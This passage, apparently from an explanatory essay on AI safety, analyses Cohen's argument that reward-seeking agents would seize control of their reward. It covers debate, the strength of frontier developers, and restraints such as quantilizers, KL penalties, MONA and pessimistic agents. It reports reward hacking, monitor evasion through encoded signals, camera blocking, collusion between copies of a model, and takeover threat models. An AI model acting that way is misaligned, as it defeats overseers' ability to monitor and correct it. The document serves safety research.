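Cohen objects to recursive reward modelling for a similar reason. He sees no level of ability at which an agent would be dangerous on its own but safe in a chain where a weaker system checks each agent's work. If the weaker system also seeks reward, it could cooperate with the agent it checks.

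The best reply to Cohen is that debate might change what agents want, so that safety wouldn't depend on a balance between rivals. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and Hilton (2025) consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. In their proposal, debate during training teaches the AI to be honest. The developers need some guarantee that the training explores the AI's possible behaviour well enough, and they keep training it during deployment to keep it honest. Buhl and colleagues present this as an outline that depends on solving several open research problems. But training can't safely let the AI explore a successful takeover, so its honesty would have to carry over from situations with lower stakes.

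Training of this kind may already help with smaller problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports this result for reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the feedback. It leaves for future work how to make judges harder to exploit and how to extend debate to tasks that have no automatic check.

It is less clear how much debate helps judges reach the right answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the earlier experiments:

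- Two studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy.
- A later study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4, which is now a very old model.
- Training language models to debate against themselves improved a judge's accuracy by about 4%.

The review also mentions Irving and Amanda Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found fake evidence and overconfident claims in transcripts of debates between AI systems. It also found debaters repeating each other almost word for word instead of checking the answer independently.

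These failures produce wrong verdicts, which Cohen considers far less dangerous than a debater that takes over. But they also matter for takeovers, because a warning protects people only if the judge understands and believes it. Debate is easier to defend as a way of checking systems that are still too weak to take over. Cohen replies that anyone could use the same methods to help build stronger systems.

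### Copies of one model

A company can run many equally capable copies of a model at once. They count as comparable agents only if one copy would resist another.

Suppose two copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let c be the probability that the two make the same choice. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5 × (1 − c) from defecting. It cooperates if c is above 5/7, or about 71%.

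This way of reasoning is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Embedded Agency* calls such problems contentious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and these agents reason evidentially. They also have a general reason to expect other agents to resemble them, because a world of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe and so gets more starting weight. The theory applies both to copies of one model and to systems that developed similar strategies separately.

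Cooperation between copies can be bad for people, especially if some copies are supposed to monitor the others. If five monitors each have an independent 50% chance of reporting a plot, at least one will report it 97% of the time. If all five always make the same decision, they will report it only 50% of the time. METR found that OpenAI agents worked together against the company's wishes in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, despite measures meant to isolate them.

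Copies don't always cooperate. Two copies of a chess program will each try to beat the other, and developers can give a copy used as a monitor different instructions, different training and its own source of reward. But if the copies wouldn't act differently when one of them tries to take control, it makes more sense to count them as one stronger agent. A world with millions of running copies could therefore still contain no comparable agent.

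### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He defines a singleton as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency could be an AI, but it could also be a world government, and a singleton can be good or bad.

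An agent can have no equals and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage. The most capable model in the world might run on a computer that its owners can easily switch off. In the strength model, an agent with a strength of 1 facing people with a strength of 9 would win only 10% of the time, even without a rival agent. A takeover also doesn't require the absence of comparable agents, since two equal agents could form a singleton by agreeing to share control, although neither could have dominated the world alone.

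If an agent of the kind Cohen describes took over, it would probably try to stop anyone from building an equal, because a future rival might interrupt its reward.

### How far apart the leading developers are

No developer seems to be far ahead of the others as of late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Unreleased models are harder to compare because outsiders can't test them side by side.

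Mathematical results give a rough indication of how companies' best AIs compare, since a difficult proof sets a minimum for what an AI can do. The proofs of Valiant's conjecture that Anthropic and then OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that neither company was far ahead, at least in mathematics. They don't rule out a large gap, though, because one company's AI might have found the problem much easier than the other's, and the second team would have learned from the first announcement that a proof was within reach.

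A model at another company also counts as a comparable agent only if it can notice a takeover attempt in time to respond. Most models cannot see into a competitor's internal network, so an agent inside that network could be the only highly capable one present, even though it has several equals elsewhere. Those equals would matter only once the attempt reached systems they could observe.

The gap between developers could also widen quickly. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and both developers' agents double in strength at the same steady rate. The shorter the doubling time, the stronger the leader's agent is relative to its rival. The last column of the table below uses the strength model, with a rival of strength 9 and people of strength 1 both resisting the leader's agent.

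| Time for strength to double | Leader's strength relative to the rival | Leader's chance of gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 52% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 64% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 88% |
| 2 weeks | about 64 times | 98% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a lead that hardly matters today could become overwhelming if AI greatly accelerated its own development. In every row of the table, the rival would reach the leader's present strength in three months, but in the last row the leader might already have won by then. The calculation assumes that faster research immediately produces a stronger agent, but building data centres and factories takes time. The rival might also catch up by copying published methods or stealing the leader's model.

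An agent could also end up without equals even if progress were slow. Governments might merge the leading projects or allow only one of them to continue. Or a capable agent might secretly sabotage its competitors' training runs, and people could keep believing it had equals after it no longer did.

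## Capable agents built not to take the best policy they find

The argument assumes an agent that looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over a long future and then carries it out. Designers could instead build an agent that picks among good policies without taking the best one, ignores rewards beyond the near future, or judges outcomes differently. Each change blocks the argument at some step, but also makes the agent perform worse.

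### Picking at random from the best plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. Its designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as the plans people would choose, weighted by how often people would choose them. The agent ranks these plans by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random from that fraction. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches 0, the agent's choice approaches the best plan that people have any chance of choosing.

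No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if people chose. With invented figures:

| Plan | Expected reward | Chance if people choose | Chance if q = 0.1 | Chance if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work | 0.40 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary work | 0.60 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Excellent work | 0.80 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% |
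| Taking control of the reward | 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If taking control counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm rises from 0.001 to 0.1 when q is 0.01, which is exactly the limit. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward only from 0.80 to 0.82 but makes a takeover ten times as likely.

The third step of Cohen's argument, in which a strong optimiser ends up with the policy that secures its reward, fails for quantilizers. A more capable quantilizer ranks plans more accurately, but the limit on harm stays the same for a given q. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe even if nobody has checked it.

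But a quantilizer's designers have to supply a distribution of plans in which harmful ones are rare, including those that do harm indirectly. For example, an agent that accepts any good enough plan might build a second agent that maximises reward. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in the trusted distribution. That condition looks harder to meet now that people at AI companies launch capable agents as part of their ordinary work.

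Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit applies only to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.1, a 20-step plan can become up to 10^20 times as likely as it was among people. Choosing the whole plan at once limits the factor to 10, but then the designers need a trusted distribution over entire plans.

It also isn't enough to know that people's plans turn out well on average. Suppose half of the plans have unmeasured effects worth −100 and the other half +100. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when unmeasured gains are limited. If only unmeasured losses are limited, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better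 guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using human demonstrations. In one, a simulated hopping robot got its reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary learners on the true goal in all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two.

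Best-of-N selection, a common way of using language models, has a similar limit. A model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one, so no answer can be more than N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to this selection, because picking the highest score can fail when the scores are a poor guide to quality.

Quantilizing works least well for tasks that people rarely manage. If people would find a certain discovery in one attempt in a million, q has to be about one in a million before the agent is likely to make it. At that q, a catastrophe that people would cause once in a million attempts could become certain. A quantilizer can therefore produce brilliant plans safely only if they are much more common than catastrophic ones in the trusted distribution.

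### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models often use a related restraint. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the original model takes it with probability β(a), then

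divergence = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) ÷ β(a))

KL divergence from the original model is measured here in nats. Making an action certain produces a divergence of about 4.6 nats if the original model would take it one time in 100, and about 10 nats if it would take it one time in 22,000. If the original model would never take the action, the divergence is infinite.

This would be strong protection if the original model behaved exactly like trustworthy people. But the model only predicts what they would do, and a careful predictor can't rule much out in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen worries that the agent can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose people would never disable an alarm, but the model gives them a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so. The agent can then disable the alarm with a divergence of about 10 nats from the model, even though its divergence from the people themselves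 is infinite.

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is general for an ideal imitator, one that weighs hypotheses about people as AIXI weighs environments. Any hypothesis that predicts people well can be extended with a clause saying that, after some event that has never happened, people will start to maximise the agent's reward. The extended hypothesis fits past behaviour just as well, because the event hasn't occurred. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the extended hypothesis keeps about a billionth of the original's weight.

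The agent can wait for the event and then behave as the clause describes. Doing so adds at most about 30 bits (21 nats) of divergence over the rest of its life. The clause can be short because "choose whatever brings the most reward" is a short instruction, however elaborate the resulting plan. More training data hardly helps. It can make the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

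They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an old open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The original Mixtral also served as the imitation of people, and the agent's divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

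With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the second model scored an empty reply as neutral, or 0.5. The first few silences used much of the agent's 20 nats, and later ones used very little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

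Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would include a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably departed further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the same budget had to cover more words. Developers who look only at the average divergence per word could miss such a change. But the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the proof relies on behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for a different reason.

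Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose an unfamiliar alarm goes off and the imitator has three hypotheses about what a person would do:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a supervisor | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
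| Wait | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | – | 20% |

The cautious probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true description of people is in the set, an agent with a limited budget can never do anything that people would never do. The chance of asking for help also shrinks over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes stays finite.

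Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. Such a restraint also leaves the reward unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that reducing the pressure to optimise doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal.

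### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can also weaken the agent's motive by shortening its horizon, as in the boxed myopic agent described earlier. That agent works in a sealed room, but the approach doesn't require one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for ordinary training called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, including much later ones. Under MONA, the credit for an action is

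credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. If it covers a camera now to collect reward tomorrow, it gets no credit unless the overseer approves of covering the camera. This removes the motive training would otherwise give the agent, so the argument fails at its first step.

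Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It got one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it got a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. The researchers ran each method ten times.

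In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. It had learned to encode applicants' nationality in its tone. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's performance didn't change.

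The third setting resembles Cohen's camera. On a small grid, an agent gets 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. If the agent first pushes one block in front of the camera, it can score with both blocks, which increases its total reward if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully short-sighted agent did the task as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of error, some horizons produced good work without tampering.

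MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The method also changes only what training rewards, so a model that already has long-term goals from another source could still pursue them.

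The protection also weakens if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and approval was based on how well that decision turned out. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through its tone, and the hacking returned. This makes MONA hard to use well, because developers will be tempted to check whether a plan works before approving it.

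The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the AlphaGo move that experts at first took for a mistake. They still expect that MONA could produce superhuman agents, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have found. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor and correct.

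### Preparing for the worst and deferring to a mentor

An agent can have a long horizon and still avoid risky plans if it judges each plan by its worst plausible result. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an ideal agent that takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its beliefs. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. The following invented figures show how this could affect Cohen's box-and-camera example:

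| Plan | Reward on the distal hypothesis | Reward on the proximal hypothesis | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Test the camera, then do whatever pays more | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Take control of the camera at once | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

An agent that gave the hypotheses equal odds and averaged the results would run the test, for an expected reward of 0.84. The pessimistic agent does the task instead, because in its worst case the test slightly lowers its reward and reveals nothing useful. It therefore has no reason to find out which hypothesis is true, so it doesn't satisfy Cohen's second assumption, that an advanced agent weighs sensibly what is worth learning.

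An accident could still show the agent that the distal hypothesis is wrong. This would happen if a leaf blew across the lens and the reward followed the camera. The agent may still avoid interfering with its reward, because some of its other models predict that an unprecedented action would end in disaster, and its experience can't rule them out. But that depends on at least one of those models being probable enough for the agent to consider.

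Extreme pessimism would make the agent useless, so it has a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to work out how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the agent lets the mentor act. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

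*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a similar idea with one or more mentors. The agent normally follows the policy it expects to bring the most reward, but a mentor takes over whenever that expected reward falls below a threshold. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn good strategies it would have missed. The agent is meant to avoid anything that every mentor would avoid. These agents are still theoretical, and a real one would need mentors who were available and competent in the situations where it was least certain.

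### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent might also have no reason to replace its reward function if it judged every future by the one it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Here, a reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. A standard agent at time k tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function in place then. The modified agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the reward function in place at time k.

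Everitt and colleagues analyse the change with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the standard agent, one such path runs through the future reward function. Using the present reward function removes that direct path, but an indirect one may remain, because the future reward function can change the agent's later actions.

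The consequences depend on whether the agent takes into account that its reward function can change. In a small grid world, the agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the function directly.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
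| Uses its present function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or alter the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function even though the function is wrong. The third accepts correction, but may also do nothing to prevent accidental damage to its reward function. According to a related 2016 result summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), self-modification is harmless if an agent judges the future by its current goals and foresees the effects of changing itself, but an agent that doesn't foresee them may change itself out of indifference.

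The analysis assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That would be false if, for example, other agents could read the function and used it to decide whether to cooperate.

The agent can also leave its reward function alone and falsify the input, which is a harder problem. The sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera is an example. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the camera image. An agent that knows it has covered the lens would then gain nothing from the false picture.

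Cohen objects that this solution works only if designers can give the agent a perfect model of its environment, as they can for chess but not for the real world. If the agent has to learn its model, he expects it to create other agents that gain power and supply the inputs its reward function scores highest. Everitt and colleagues do allow the agent to learn its model, so Cohen may overstate what their proposal requires. But someone must then write a reward function that interprets the learned beliefs correctly. It has to distinguish "the box displays 1" from "the camera sees 1" inside a model that nobody designed, and writing such a function is a large part of what Cohen says we can't do.

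A recent practical test does not refute the objection. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that checks surprising experiences before learning from them. The agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and compares their behaviour using its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it behaves worse by that estimate.

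In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent avoided the exploits that ordinary agents learned, and it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If its estimates are always within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can lower the true result by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. But the agent first needs examples free of hacking, which the researchers collected for the grid worlds by removing the exploit. In most experiments, they also let it use the environment's true rules to compare the copies. For a grid world with a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, they supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket. A designer of Cohen's agent would have no such model.

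Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to work out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Cohen considers this idea potentially promising. But the safe policy never covers the camera, so the agent would never learn which of the two hypotheses is true. It would have to pursue reward under both, and Cohen expects it would devote vast resources both to guarding the paper and to improving the world. People might survive, but they would have given up a good deal of control.

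### Whether restrained agents can compete

All these designs give up reward that an unrestrained agent might get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that limiting the amount of optimisation probably won't be worthwhile, because it weakens all of the agent's planning, including harmless planning. It is more favourable to short horizons, which need not hurt performance on short tasks. Cohen and colleagues describe their cautious imitator as a route to "decently-superhuman performance", not to the best performance possible.

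These restraints should reduce performance only a little where people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it, and a lot where the best step looks like a mistake. Developers can loosen most of them gradually, by lowering q, raising the divergence budget or lengthening the horizon. Each change may visibly improve performance while adding risk that no one notices until something goes wrong.

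The further ahead a developer is, the more it can restrain its agent without losing its lead. Suppose a restrained design halves an agent's strength. A developer three months ahead would lose its entire lead by adopting the design if strength doubles every three months, but only one month of it if strength doubles every month. Competitors would also have to show restraint. If each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would is about 35%.

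An agent with no equals would be under less pressure of this kind, so its developer could keep q large and the horizon short. The limits also don't depend on other agents, so a quantilizer that multiplies a risk by at most 100 does so with or without a rival. Agents limited in this way are an exception to the claim that a better optimiser is more likely to take control when no comparable agent exists.

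But if the restraint fails, no comparable agent will be there to resist. Small risks would also accumulate over long use. If people would choose a catastrophic plan once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose it once in ten million. Over a million independent decisions, the chance of it choosing the plan at least once would then be nearly 10%.

A restrained agent may not remain without equals for long, either. An agent that stays close to what trustworthy people would do has no drive to stop anyone from building a rival, unlike the agent in Cohen's argument. If another developer later builds an unrestrained agent of similar or greater ability, people would have the restrained agent as an ally, but it wouldn't use some of the strategies available to its opponent.
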